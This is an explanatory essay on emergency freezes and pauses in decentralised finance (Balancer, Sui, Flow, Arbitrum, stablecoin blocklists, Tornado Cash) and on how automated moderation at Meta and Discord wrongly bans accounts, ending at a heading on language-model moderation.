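Balancer is an exchange without a central operator. Users deposit tokens in pools, and traders swap tokens with those pools. On 3 November 2025, attackers took more than $100 million from pools on nine blockchains, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025). SecurityWeek's *DeFi Protocol Balancer Starts Recovering Funds Stolen in $128 Million Heist* explains that the attackers bundled many trades into one transaction and pushed a pool's liquidity extremely low. At that level, a normally negligible rounding error distorted the price of a share in the pool, and the attackers traded at the false price.

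Balancer had deliberately given up the power to pause many of its older pools. Balancer's *Emergency Pause* describes the original policy for the core of its second version. Authorised people could pause trading for the first three months, after which the system would become "unstoppable". Users could always withdraw during a pause, and the people who triggered it got no access to the funds. Balancer thought that any serious flaw would probably appear early and that users should not have to trust its administrators for ever.

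Individual Balancer pools usually had a pause window of six months. A 2024 proposal to Balancer's members, *Payload PR*, extended this to four years for new "version 6" pools. It followed a hack in which, according to the proposal, a working pause could have prevented all losses. The proposal also included a plan to stop people from creating more version 5 pools, whose window had run out, but it could not restore the pause in existing ones.

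When the attack came, version 5 and version 6 pools had the same flaw, but only version 6 had a working pause function. Automatic controls run by Hypernative, a security company that monitors Balancer, triggered on every affected network within 20 minutes of the first alert, according to Rekt's *Balancer*. A minute later, Balancer had paused every version 6 pool that it could, but the attacker went on emptying version 5 pools. ForkLog also reported that the automatic suspension saved the version 6 pools from heavy losses.

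This comparison is better evidence that pausing helps than the averages across 52 cases, because the flaw, the attacker and the day were the same. The benefit may still be smaller than it appears if the attacker started with the pools that nobody could stop.

As in 2016, friendly hackers could protect the money in the remaining version 5 pools only by doing roughly what the thief was doing and taking it first. Xeonus and 0xDanko, in *[BIP-892] Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*, report that Balancer and the security company Certora removed about $4.1 million from pools that attackers had not yet reached. Outside hackers returned another $3.9 million.

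In a proposal published by Goverland, Hypernative later asked for authority to pause pools in Balancer's third version and, in the worst case, whole vaults. The company's software had just shown why speed is useful, but the new authority would also mean that a false alarm from one outside company could pause more of Balancer.

### Sui froze first and voted later

On 22 May 2025 an attacker took $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Jakobson reports in *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users* that the attacker did not convert the money fast enough, and Sui's validators froze $162 million of it. They did this by refusing transactions from two of the attacker's addresses. A validator can check who sent a transaction without running it, which avoids the flaw that defeated Ethereum's plan to freeze The DAO's money.

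The freeze could not return the money, because only the attacker had the keys. Cetus therefore asked for a change to Sui's software that would move the money without the attacker's signature. The Sui Foundation organised a vote among validators, weighted by the coins that they and their customers had staked. To pass, the proposal needed more than half of the stake to vote yes or no, and more stake in favour than against. The vote could last seven days, but it ended after two, with validators representing 90.9% of the stake in favour.

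The upgrade let one specified address act as the attacker for only two transactions, both fixed in advance, one for each frozen account. Sui Foundation's *SIP 68* adds that the code would check the result of the vote before moving the money. The money would go to a wallet that needed four of six signatures. Cetus, the foundation and the security company OtterSec each held two of the keys.

The Sui result and the 4.5% turnout in the vote on The DAO measure different things, although the Sui result looks far more convincing. Sui's validators voted with their customers' coins, including those of customers who paid no attention. A customer who disagreed could move her stake to another validator. The foundation excluded its own stake from the count to stay neutral, but it had also agreed to lend money to Cetus as part of the recovery plan.

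More importantly, this vote came after the freeze. By then, the choice was between returning the money and leaving it frozen, and few people had a reason to prefer the second. The vote authorized the recovery, but validators had saved the money days earlier by agreeing among themselves to block two addresses.

### Flow restricted accounts instead of rolling back

In December 2025, an attacker created counterfeit tokens on the Flow blockchain. The system lets people move tokens but not copy them. According to Flow (2026), the attacker got around this by disguising a token as ordinary data, which can be copied. The attacker then doubled small amounts 42 times in a row. Starting from 0.02 of a token, this gives 87.96 billion, the number of counterfeit FLOW tokens that investigators found.

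The first malicious transaction came at 23:25 Pacific time on 26 December. Flow's checks on total token supply did not trigger, because the attacker was copying existing tokens instead of using the function that issues new ones. The first warning came at 01:30, and validators halted the network at 05:23, two minutes after the attacker's last transfer. By then the attacker had moved about $3.9 million to other blockchains.

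Several exchanges limited the loss by freezing the attacker's deposits on arrival. Flow's figure probably understates the loss, because it includes only what left the network, and Flow's timeline shows heavy selling of counterfeit tokens on exchanges from 01:00.

Validators then had to choose how to repair the ledger. A rollback would have restored a copy from before the attack and erased every transaction since. It would not have changed the separate records kept by exchanges and bridges. A customer who had moved 100 tokens from Flow to Ethereum after that copy was made would have got them back on Flow and still had 100 on Ethereum. On 28 December, Flow (2025) posted that it was synchronising its partners with "the restored state of the Flow ledger", but the next day it was still consulting them about how to restart. It later promised to distinguish proposals from final decisions more clearly.

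Flow chose to keep its transaction history and restrict the accounts that might hold counterfeits. Investigators first listed about 1,500 addresses, including accounts with only indirect links to the attacker, and cut the list to 1,060 before the network reopened on 29 December. The owners of the restricted accounts could see their balances but not move them.

Flow points out that the 1,060 restricted accounts were under 0.01% of all accounts. That is a good measure of how many people the restriction spared, but not of its accuracy. Only a small percentage of the restricted accounts belonged to the attacker. Most had received counterfeit tokens through ordinary trades, and their owners had broken no rule. Considered as penalties, the restrictions on those accounts were false positives, even if freezing the tokens was a sensible precaution. Flow lifted many of the restrictions within 24 hours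 of reopening, after checking that the accounts held no counterfeits.

The halt affected far more people. Nobody could make an ordinary transaction on Flow for about two days, and the part of the network that runs Ethereum-style programs stayed closed until 2 January. Elem and Talmon's formula counts disruption once, however long it lasts, on the grounds that a longer pause does not affect more people. But a longer pause does affect the same people for longer. A borrower with a payment due on the second day, for example, might have been able to make it on time if the halt had lasted only one day.

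### Powers that expire

To remove counterfeit tokens, Flow's validators gave a governance council temporary power to seize and destroy tokens in restricted accounts. On 30 January, Flow (2026) announced that the council had destroyed 87.4 billion tokens and that the technical repair was complete. Flow had promised to revoke the council's power after the repair, but the announcement does not mention revocation.

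Temporary powers can outlast their purpose. Elem and Talmon cite Israel's state of emergency, which governments have renewed repeatedly since 1948, partly because other laws came to depend on it. By contrast, after recovering the stolen tokens, StakeWise began a vote to give up its committee's power. A project can avoid relying on such restraint by writing an expiry date into the code. Balancer did this, but its powers expired before anyone had found the flaw.

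Elem and Talmon propose two remedies. A pause power could expire only after the project has passed certain tests, such as a mathematical proof of the code's properties or a long period in which bug bounties turn up nothing critical. Alternatively, the holders of the power could be required to seek renewal at intervals. Renewal looks safer, because some of the pools that Balancer lost had run for years without anyone exploiting the flaw and might well have passed a test based on their track record.

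Lido, a service that stakes ether for its users, has a system close to renewal for emergency powers. Under its *CircuitBreaker*, which stays in place indefinitely, a committee can pause the contracts assigned to it without waiting for a vote. To keep this power, each committee must send a signal, called a heartbeat, before its current authority expires, initially after one year. If it misses the deadline, only the members can restore the power. Once a committee has paused a contract, it needs a new appointment before it can pause that contract again.

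Lido also limits the length of each pause, initially to 21 days. It calculated this limit by adding up the time needed for the slowest likely decision: about ten days for two consecutive votes, a compulsory delay of four days, and seven days for analysis. Lido warns that a pause under its earlier system, GateSeal, could end before the members had finished deciding. An attacker could simply wait for such a pause to end, and Lido had to add another mechanism to extend it.

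### When the override is the target

The strongest reason to leave out an override is that somebody may steal it or force its holders to use it. In October 2024, attackers took about $50 million from Radiant Capital, a lending system, by compromising the hardware wallets of people trusted with its signing keys. Radiant's council limited the damage by pausing its markets on three blockchains within two hours and later removing the compromised signers.

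Replacing key holders with a vote doesn't remove the danger of abuse. Elem and Talmon cite a study that found hidden backdoors and malicious proposals among 3,348 organisations governed by smart contracts. MakerDAO has retired a mechanism that let its members shut down the entire system in an emergency. Elem and Talmon say such a mechanism is hard to keep partly because someone could trigger it maliciously.

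The damage from a stolen key depends mainly on what the key can do. In the earlier example, a pause causes $1 million of disruption. Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone misuses the key. If the key can only pause trading, misuse adds $20,000 to the expected cost. If it can also move $100 million of deposits, misuse adds as much as $2 million. The formula has no separate term for the expected loss from misuse, so a designer has to include it in the standing cost. A power to pause is therefore much easier to justify than a power to seize or reassign assets, even when the same people would hold both.

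A pause can still do serious harm if nobody can end it. The 2024 Balancer proposal warned that outsiders might coerce the exchange's administrators into pausing the pools and then revoking everyone else's right to restart them. Users could withdraw their money, but the exchange would be permanently shut down.

Some projects give the powers to pause and restart a system to different people. Gearbox's *Pausable/Unpausable admin* allows one person to pause quickly but recommends requiring several signatures to resume. Base also separates the two roles so that more people can hold the power to pause. Separating the roles protects users from a thief who wants to restart a system before its developers have repaired it, but it does not help if the people who must agree to restart are under pressure. Lido's time limit covers that case because the pause ends after 21 days unless the members decide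 to extend it.

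## Who owns frozen funds

A freeze stops money from moving, but someone still has to decide who should get it. This was fairly easy after the Cetus theft on Sui, because only the thief competed with the exchange's users for the money. It became much harder in 2026, after two large thefts that investigators attributed to North Korea. After the first, people with unpaid court judgments against North Korea claimed the frozen money.

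### The KelpDAO freeze

KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token that represents ether its users have staked. On 18 April 2026 an attacker tricked the bridge that carries rsETH between blockchains into releasing 116,500 tokens, worth roughly $292 million, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). The bridge used LayerZero's technology and relied on a single verifier to confirm that messages were genuine. LayerZero blamed KelpDAO for choosing to use only one verifier, and KelpDAO answered that this was the default setting.

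No staked ether backed the new tokens, but the lending system Aave accepted them as collateral. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* reports that the attacker used them to drain more than $200 million in ether from Aave, leaving Aave's lenders with the bad debt. LayerZero's investigators thought the attacker was probably Lazarus, a North Korean state hacking group.

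About 30,766 ether, worth $71 million, ended up on Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum. Holders of Arbitrum's ARB token govern it by vote, but it has a Security Council of twelve people for emergencies. Any nine of them can rewrite the network's core contracts without waiting for a vote.

Late on 20 April, New York time, the council used this power to take the ether without the attacker's key. *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council's own account, explains how. Arbitrum receives messages from Ethereum through a contract called the inbox, which normally reports the true sender of each message. The council replaced the inbox with a version that could name any address as the sender. It then sent a message in the name of the attacker's address that ordered a transfer of the ether. Finally, it restored the original inbox. All three steps ran as a single operation.

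The council called this a freeze, but it went further than the first freeze on Sui, which left the coins where they were. The council moved the ether to a holding address without giving it to anyone, and said that only a decision by Arbitrum's members could release it.

Most replies on Arbitrum's forum welcomed the rescue, though several asked for rules. One member asked when the council may do this and whether the authorities must request it. (Arbitrum said it had acted with "input from law enforcement" about the attacker's identity.) Another, Robby Greenfield, pointed out that the council had shown it could impersonate any address and that nothing limited this ability to recovering stolen funds. The Defiant quotes a harsher critic, Duo Nine, who said that with a good enough justification "any assets on Arbitrum can be taken from your wallet".

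Greenfield also praised the council for freezing the funds within hours, but the council took about two days. The rescue worked because the attacker had left the ether on Arbitrum all that time. The rescue recovered about a quarter of the stolen $292 million, and the attacker was still moving other money into Bitcoin after the freeze.

### A claim from North Korea's creditors

On 25 April, Aave Labs, KelpDAO and colleagues asked Arbitrum's members to release the ether to a joint effort to repay rsETH holders (*[Constitutional] AIP*, 2026). An AIP is an Arbitrum Improvement Proposal, and a "constitutional" one must go through the longest voting procedure. The members backed the idea in a preliminary vote with 90.96% support, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026).

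On the evening of 1 May, during that vote, lawyers served a restraining notice on "Arbitrum DAO", the organisation of ARB holders. Their clients held three sets of judgments that US courts had entered against North Korea between 2010 and 2016. Charlie Gerstein, one of the lawyers, posted the notice in the forum thread about the proposal. The listed judgments total about $877 million before interest, so the frozen ether would cover about 8% of them.

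The notice relied on a New York rule for collecting unpaid judgments. It bars anyone holding property in which a debtor "has an interest" from transferring it for up to a year, unless a court allows it. Disobedience is contempt of court. Gerstein and two other lawyers signed the notice with the federal court's authorisation, but no judge had yet found that the ether belonged to North Korea. Two freezes now applied to the ether, though nobody had decided who owned it.

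The rule has a safeguard that the council's freeze lacked. If creditors name specific property in a notice and it belongs to someone other than their debtor, they are liable to the owner for any damage the restraint causes. This gives creditors a reason to check their claim before they freeze anything.

ARB holders now had reason to worry about voting. Inabinet (2026), in *Arbitrum DAO Approves $70M ETH Release Despite Court-Imposed Restraining Order*, warned that moving the ether before a court ruling could expose members to unlimited personal liability. Aave Labs had promised to cover such losses, but Inabinet doubted that the promise would protect anyone in court or that the company could afford to keep it.

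Aave LLC, the company's American arm, asked the court on 4 May to cancel the notice. The judge heard the arguments two days later and on 8 May chose a compromise, which Aave Labs and colleagues described in an amended proposal. Arbitrum's members could vote to send the ether to a wallet that Aave LLC controlled, and nobody who started, voted on or took part in the transaction would violate the notice. The restraint would still apply to the ether after the transfer and would bind Aave LLC as if the lawyers had originally served the notice on Aave. Aave could hold the ether but not spend, lend or distribute it.

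The order let Arbitrum hand the problem to someone else. It may also have improved the creditors' position, because a court can enforce an order against one American company much more easily than against thousands of token holders. The order changed little for rsETH holders at first. Aave Labs and colleagues planned to borrow replacement funds so that users would not have to wait for the judge, which would replace some of the delay with borrowing costs.

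L2BEAT's governance team, which votes on behalf of other ARB holders, supported the transfer and denied that outside legal pressure had forced it on the members. This is narrowly true, because the court permitted the vote but did not require it. But members had originally backed a wallet that needed signatures from three of four organisations, and they were now choosing a different recipient because they had received a notice threatening them with contempt.

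Another voter noticed that the transaction would move 0.05 ether less than the proposal stated. The difference, about $100, would cover the network's fee, which for this type of transaction can come only from the account being emptied. The voter feared that a court would not accept using stolen property to pay for its own transfer. Others thought Arbitrum could make up the difference.

The order of 8 May did not settle the main question of whether, and when, the ether may go to rsETH holders. The amended proposal did not put that question to Arbitrum's members either.

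### Thief's title or debtor's property

Aave's side relies on the old rule that a thief gains no title to what he steals. If North Korea never owned the ether, its creditors cannot collect it, because a creditor can normally take only what the debtor owns. On this view, giving the ether to the creditors would compensate one group of North Korea's victims with property taken from another.

The creditors rely on the word "interest", which is broader than ownership. They argue that North Korea had an interest in the ether when the council took it, because hackers working for North Korea had held it. To succeed, they need a court to accept that Lazarus carried out the theft, that its property counts as the state's, and that control of an asset without any right to it is an interest creditors can reach. The last step looks the weakest, because it would also let a burglar's creditors claim the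 goods he stole.

However, Aave's program lent the attacker the ether in exchange for collateral that turned out to be worthless, which resembles fraud more than theft. In ordinary commercial law, a thief gets no title, but someone who tricks an owner into handing over goods can get a "voidable" title, which lasts until the owner cancels the deal. The creditors could argue that North Korea held such a title for two days.

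Even then, the deceived owner usually comes ahead of the fraudster's existing creditors, who gave nothing for the goods. The exception for innocent buyers would not obviously help people whose judgments are ten years old. So Aave seems to have the better argument on ownership, but it is less clear who the right victims are, because the ether came from Aave's lenders and the recovery plan would use it to restore the backing of rsETH.

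If code is law, Aave made a valid loan, the attacker owned the ether, and North Korea's creditors can collect it. Anyone who wants the money returned to users has to appeal to something outside the code, such as the law of theft or fraud.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The US government attributed this theft to North Korea as well. A small part of the money reached Arbitrum, where the Security Council took it shortly after midnight UTC by the same method as in April. The council froze about 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB, worth some $30 million in total according to *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (Brooks, 2026).

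The council acted within a day, compared with two days in April. It cited no public criteria of the kind forum members had requested then, and apparently had still not adopted any.

As before, the council left the release to the members. On 5 November Binance asked them to send the assets to a recovery address. 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, sets out the expected timetable:

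| Stage | Expected time |
|---|---|
| Discussion on the forum | 1 week |
| Preliminary vote | 1 week |
| Binding vote | 2 weeks |
| Waiting period and execution | About 18 days |

Binance expected the whole procedure to take about 49 days. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reported that the binding vote reached its quorum on 2 December, with 160.6 million ARB in favour, above the required 150 million. Voting was due to close on 4 December, and a delay of at least 18 days follows, so the assets cannot move before about 22 December.

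The frozen ARB could have affected a vote like this, because it amounts to almost half the minimum quorum. If the hackers had kept it, they could have voted with it on Arbitrum's affairs after some preparation.

Binance's claim is simpler than the KelpDAO victims' claim. The hackers took the assets from Binance's own wallets, with no loan in between, and Binance says it has already covered its customers' losses. But the creditors' notice of 1 May also covers North Korean property that comes into Arbitrum's possession later, and the New York rule lets such a notice run for a year. Unless a court has ended or narrowed the notice, the creditors could argue that it reaches the Binance assets too. To succeed, they would need a court to accept that North Korea has an interest in those assets.

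The proposal allows for such claims. Binance promised to pause the process if a court order restricts the transfer. Three companies in its group also promised to compensate the Arbitrum Foundation, the council's members and Offchain Labs, which develops Arbitrum, without limit. This protects the people who carry out the release. Someone with a better claim to the assets would still have to go to court, because the members vote on a proposal and have no duty to hear the other side.

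### The Abu Dhabi freezing order

The council's $30 million is about 1% of what various organisations froze after the Binance theft. Varghese's *Binance wins $6.5 billion asset-freezing order from Abu Dhabi court* puts the total at about $2.85 billion, most of it in tokens issued by two companies, Tether and Circle. Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026) reports that the issuers blocked balances within an hour.

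These companies could freeze the tokens quickly, but returning them was riskier. If Circle gave $100 million to Binance and a court later found that someone else owned it, Circle might have to pay twice. Issuers and custodians therefore wanted a formal legal basis before returning anything, according to Basis Desk's *Binance Wins Abu Dhabi Court Order to Recover Frozen Hack Assets* (2026).

In November Binance obtained a worldwide freezing order against the unidentified hackers from the courts of Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial district with its own legal system. The order covers up to $6.5 billion and requires 18 companies, including Circle, to keep the stolen tokens frozen. DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto* explains that Binance can serve the order on the hackers through the blockchain and that it comes with a "living list" of 26,000 addresses,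 which grows as investigators trace more of the money.

The claim is for $6.5 billion, more than twice what anyone has frozen. A court can forbid unknown hackers to move their coins, but they are unlikely to obey. The order has practical force only where a company that obeys courts controls the token or account.

The living list can also catch innocent recipients, as Flow's restrictions did, because stolen coins pass through exchanges and ordinary trades. With 26,000 addresses on the list, even a 1% error rate would mean that 260 were added by mistake.

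The order preserved the assets but did not award them to Binance. The court set a further hearing for 1 December. Meanwhile, a US court has authorised the government to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of the same frozen assets, and investigators are pursuing forfeiture, which would give the government ownership. EconoTimes' *U.S. Court Authorizes Seizure or Restraint of More Than $1.2 Billion* (2026) notes that this authorisation does not show that the government has seized all the assets it covers or returned any of them.

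### How Tether and Circle block an address

Tether issues USDT and Circle issues USDC. Both are stablecoins, tokens meant to stay at a fixed price, in this case one dollar. Each company holds reserves, redeems its tokens for dollars, and has written a blocklist into its token's contract.

On Ethereum, an employee with the right key adds an address to the blocklist, and the contract then rejects transfers from it. Circle's contract also rejects transfers to a blocked address, but Tether's checks only the sender, so a blocked holder can still receive USDT that she cannot spend. Tether can also destroy the tokens at a blocked address and issue new ones to somebody else, so it can repay a victim without the thief's key. Circle's contract has no function for destroying a blocked holder's tokens, although Circle can change the contract's code.

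The block affects only one token. A thief who swaps USDC for ether before Circle acts holds an asset that no issuer can freeze, and the FBI observed that the Binance hackers were mainly converting their proceeds into ether. An issuer that waits for a court order may therefore find the address empty, and on Arbitrum the network's emergency council had to act to freeze ether.

Neither contract includes a warning to the holder or an appeal process. The block is recorded publicly on the blockchain, but most people would find out when a payment failed. A blocked holder can write to the company, which may refer her to the police force or court that asked for the block. If that fails, she has to sue, possibly in another country and without the money she needs for a lawyer.

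A holder is better placed when a court orders the freeze, as in *Hurlock v. Kelsier Ventures*. Investors sued the promoters of LIBRA, a cryptocurrency that collapsed in February 2025 soon after Argentina's president, Javier Milei, publicised it. In May a federal judge in New York ordered a temporary freeze, and Circle blocked two addresses holding about $57.6 million in USDC. The defendants contested the freeze, and in August Judge Jennifer Rochon lifted it because the investors had not shown that they would suffer irreparable harm without it. The defendants had not tried to hide the money, and damages could compensate the investors if they won.

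The judge asked whether the freeze was still necessary and did not decide whether the promoters had cheated anyone. A court can decide whether a freeze is necessary much sooner than it can decide who owns the money, and the defendants got an answer in about three months. But when an issuer blocks someone at the request of the police, that person has no hearing date at which the issuer must justify the block.

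### Tornado Cash and contracts that nobody controls

Tether and Circle can block an address because they control the contracts behind their tokens. In the Tornado Cash litigation, American courts had to decide whether a government can block a contract that nobody controls.

Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that hides where money came from. Many users deposit the same amount of ether into a common pool. Each can later withdraw that amount to a new address by proving mathematically that she made one of the deposits, without revealing which. This protects the privacy of honest users but also helped Lazarus launder stolen funds. In 2020 the developers gave up the power to change or remove the main contracts, so the pools run without an operator.

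In August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to use its contracts. The Treasury relied on a 1977 law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows the government to block property in which a foreign person has an interest. Six users sued and lost in the trial court, but in November 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*.

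The court reasoned that property has to be something a person can own, and that an owner can keep other people out. Nobody can stop anyone from using Tornado Cash's unchangeable contracts, not even the people who wrote them. The Treasury also argued that its regulations defined property to include contracts and services of every kind. The court answered that a legal contract needs at least two parties who agree, and these programs had nobody on the other side. It also said the programs were not services, because a service requires somebody to perform it and people used these tools by themselves.

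The court also noted that the sanctions had stopped only people who obey American law from using the contracts. North Korean hackers kept using them, because a sanctions list cannot make an unchangeable program reject a transaction.

The ruling interpreted one statute, which the judges said Congress could update, so it does not establish a general principle that code is law. The ether inside the pools is still property, and the government can still sanction the hackers who put it there. The reasoning would not protect a contract that its developers can change, such as Arbitrum's inbox or Circle's USDC.

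In March 2025 the Treasury took Tornado Cash off the list and argued that the lawsuit no longer served any purpose. The trial court disagreed because the Treasury could sanction the contracts again. In April the court declared the listing unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it.

The government could still prosecute the people behind the software. In August 2025 a jury in New York convicted one of Tornado Cash's developers, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jurors could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions.

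## How automated moderation bans the wrong accounts

A social media company controls its own software, so it can reverse almost any mistaken ban until it deletes the account's data. It can do this without persuading validators or rewriting a blockchain. Wrongful bans last because staff don't notice them, or because the company treats the case as closed.

### From a flagged post to a deleted account

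Suppose a chess teacher posts a photograph of a board on Instagram. Software compares the photograph with a database of known harmful images. It reduces each image to a short code, designed so that similar images get similar codes, because a search for exact copies would miss a picture that had been cropped. It flags the photograph if its code is close to one in the database. Unrelated images sometimes have similar codes, so the software can flag a harmless photograph.

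Matching cannot find new material, so platforms also use classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to score how likely each post is to break a rule. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, a language model can do the same job and should cope better with satire and changing slang, which confuse older classifiers. The platform then sets thresholds for acting on the scores. It might remove posts that score above 0.95, send those between 0.7 and 0.95 to a human reviewer, and leave the rest alone.

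If Meta removes the photograph, the teacher may also get a strike. Under Meta's *Counting strikes* (2025), strikes expire after a year, and most violations don't earn one if the post is more than 90 days old. A first strike usually brings only a warning. After five, Meta may remove the account, according to Meta's *Disabling accounts* (2025). Facebook users can also face temporary suspensions of increasing length, but Meta does not use these on Instagram, according to *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) by the Oversight Board, a panel Meta set up to review its decisions. An Instagram user can therefore go straight from losing features such as live video to losing the whole account.

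Requiring several strikes protects users against random errors. If 9% of strikes were mistakes and the mistakes were independent, all five strikes against an account would be wrong only about six times in a million. But a teacher who posts chessboards every week can trigger the same faulty match each time, so the errors against her are not independent. One mistaken strike can also push someone over the limit. At the same 9% rate, and with independent mistakes, about 38% of accounts with five strikes would have at least one mistaken strike.

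In the most serious cases, Meta can disable an account before it reaches five strikes. One post that Meta classes as child sexual exploitation is enough. Meta may also act on weaker signals, such as liking or saving prohibited material, or belonging to a group that it has removed. Few people would want a platform to wait for a fifth offence against a child, but acting on the first means that a single error can end an account over the most serious kind of accusation.

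A suspended user usually has 180 days to appeal, according to Fox News' *Meta launches community notes for Facebook to replace fact-checking*. If she misses the deadline or loses, Meta permanently disables the account and accepts no further requests for review.

| Stage | Effect on the teacher | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Match or high score | Her post disappears | Staff can restore the post |
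| Strikes | She loses features | Strikes expire after a year |
| Suspension | She loses access, and nobody can see her profile | A successful appeal |
| Permanent disabling | She cannot ask for another review | Staff can restore the account, but she cannot require it |
| **Deletion of data** | **Her photographs, messages and contacts are gone** | **Nothing, unless a copy exists** |

A ban becomes technically irreversible when Meta deletes the account, but under Meta's own procedure it becomes legally irreversible earlier, when the appeal fails or the deadline passes. If the teacher's appeal fails in the first week, she therefore loses the rest of her 180 days.

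### One billion accounts

If 0.1% of a platform's one billion accounts break a serious rule, a detector that catches 95% of violators and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent accounts produces 950,000 correct bans and 999,000 wrong ones. About half of the bans are wrong, as in the smaller example of hijacked accounts.

The result is worse for rarer offences. If only 0.01% of accounts broke the rule, the same detector would produce 95,000 correct bans and 999,900 wrong ones. Offences that platforms ban people for on the first violation tend to be rare, so they need a much more accurate detector than spam does.

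This table puts numbers on the trade between wrongful bans and missed violators. The middle row is the original example, and the other two use invented rates:

| Threshold | Violators caught | Innocent accounts flagged | Correct bans | Wrong bans | Violators missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 0.5% | 990,000 | 4,995,000 | 10,000 |
| Middle | 95% | 0.1% | 950,000 | 999,000 | 50,000 |
| High | 80% | 0.02% | 800,000 | 199,800 | 200,000 |

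Moving from the high threshold to the middle one catches another 150,000 violators but adds about five wrongful bans for each. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches only 40,000 more and adds about 100 wrongful bans for each. A platform might reasonably accept the low threshold for hiding a post until someone reviews it, but that threshold would be hard to justify for deleting accounts.

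In 2025, Meta accepted less enforcement in exchange for fewer mistakes. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, wrote that January that one or two in every ten removals might have been mistakes, according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026). Meta then focused its automated enforcement on illegal and severe content, and by May it reported about half as many mistakes in the United States. Social Media Today objected that a platform that enforces less will inevitably make fewer mistakes, and pointed to a steep fall in Meta's action against bullying and harassment.

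Real detectors can do much better than the one in the example. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision, the share of removals that were correct, at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. To reach 91% precision while catching 95% of violators, the detector in the example could flag only about one in 10,600 innocent accounts.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that about one in ten removals was wrong, and also that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. The second figure makes errors sound much rarer because it is a share of hundreds of billions of posts, most of which nobody would have considered removing. Meta counted more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in that quarter, according to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*.

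All these figures concern posts, so they don't measure how many account bans were wrong. A post can break the rules even when the account's owner has done nothing.

### Why innocent users lose their accounts

The simplest cause is that the software misclassifies a post. In June 2025 Instagram permanently disabled the business account of Madison Archer, a beautician, after she posted a video of herself with her daughter. Meta had mistaken the video for child sexual exploitation. She appealed within minutes and lost. SmarterArticles reports that Meta restored the account and apologised only after ABC News in Australia asked about it.

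Automated moderation can wrongly flag behaviour as well as content. On 17 October 2026 Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, at the height of a national day of action. A Meta executive first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day he said that the company's security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts in rapid bursts, and that automated protections had wrongly taken the account down. The account was invisible for about 90 minutes, and its administrators could not get in for several hours, by which time most of the day was over (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*).

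When hackers take over an account, a detector may correctly flag a post, but the platform may wrongly blame the account's owner for it. Athenia Rodney runs JuneteenthNY, a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the United States. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta deleted her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them.

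Meta's precision figure would not count the ban of a hacked account as a mistake if the hackers had posted prohibited material. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers sample removed content and label each item as violating or not. They don't ask who posted it. Better AI may still reduce such bans by detecting the takeover before the account is banned. Meta (2026) describes a test in which a system recognised a takeover from a login in a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile. Each of these looked harmless by itself to a human reviewer.

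Bans also spread between accounts. Under Meta's *Account Integrity*, the company may disable any account whose owner has already lost another, or one with "close linkage" to a network of violators. Charles Fossett-Lee, who owns a children's gym in Santa Barbara, lost the gym's Facebook and Instagram accounts, a personal account and an Instagram account for a husky called Miss Odyn, according to ABC7 News' *7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts*. The husky's account was probably disabled because of its link to Fossett-Lee.

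Banning a user's other accounts is meant to stop scammers who may have several ready, but it can also turn one mistaken ban into several. Reviewing each account separately may not help if every ban relies on the first. Some users who told the Oversight Board about their bans had opened new accounts to pay for customer support, then lost those too for evading the original ban.

### Discord's bug

Discord, a chat service with more than 200 million monthly users, guarded against false matches by having staff review flagged images before imposing any penalty. During the review, the software was meant only to pause the user's uploads. In 2026 a bug made it ban the account instead and keep the ban in place after staff had cleared the user, according to Discord's statement in GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026).

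Discord counted about 8,200 wrongful bans from May to early July and another 200 over one weekend. The flagged images included chessboards, game textures and Minecraft inventory grids. Discord said it had restored everyone, but Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) reported that readers disputed this in a note attached to the company's post.

The reviewers seem to have done their job, but the software never carried out their decisions. A more accurate matching system would have reduced the number of victims without fixing this bug. Discord could have found the bug much earlier by counting the accounts that staff had cleared but that were still banned, which should always be close to zero. The bug ran for about two months, until users began comparing notes about grids. The earlier victims had posted various harmless images, which probably made the pattern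 harder to see.

An overall accuracy figure would not have helped either, because the bug affected fewer than one in 20,000 users. Averages can also hide larger faults that are brief. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug more than doubled false positives during "a very brief period" in late 2025, while the error rate for the rest of the quarter stayed about the same.

### Meta's move to language models

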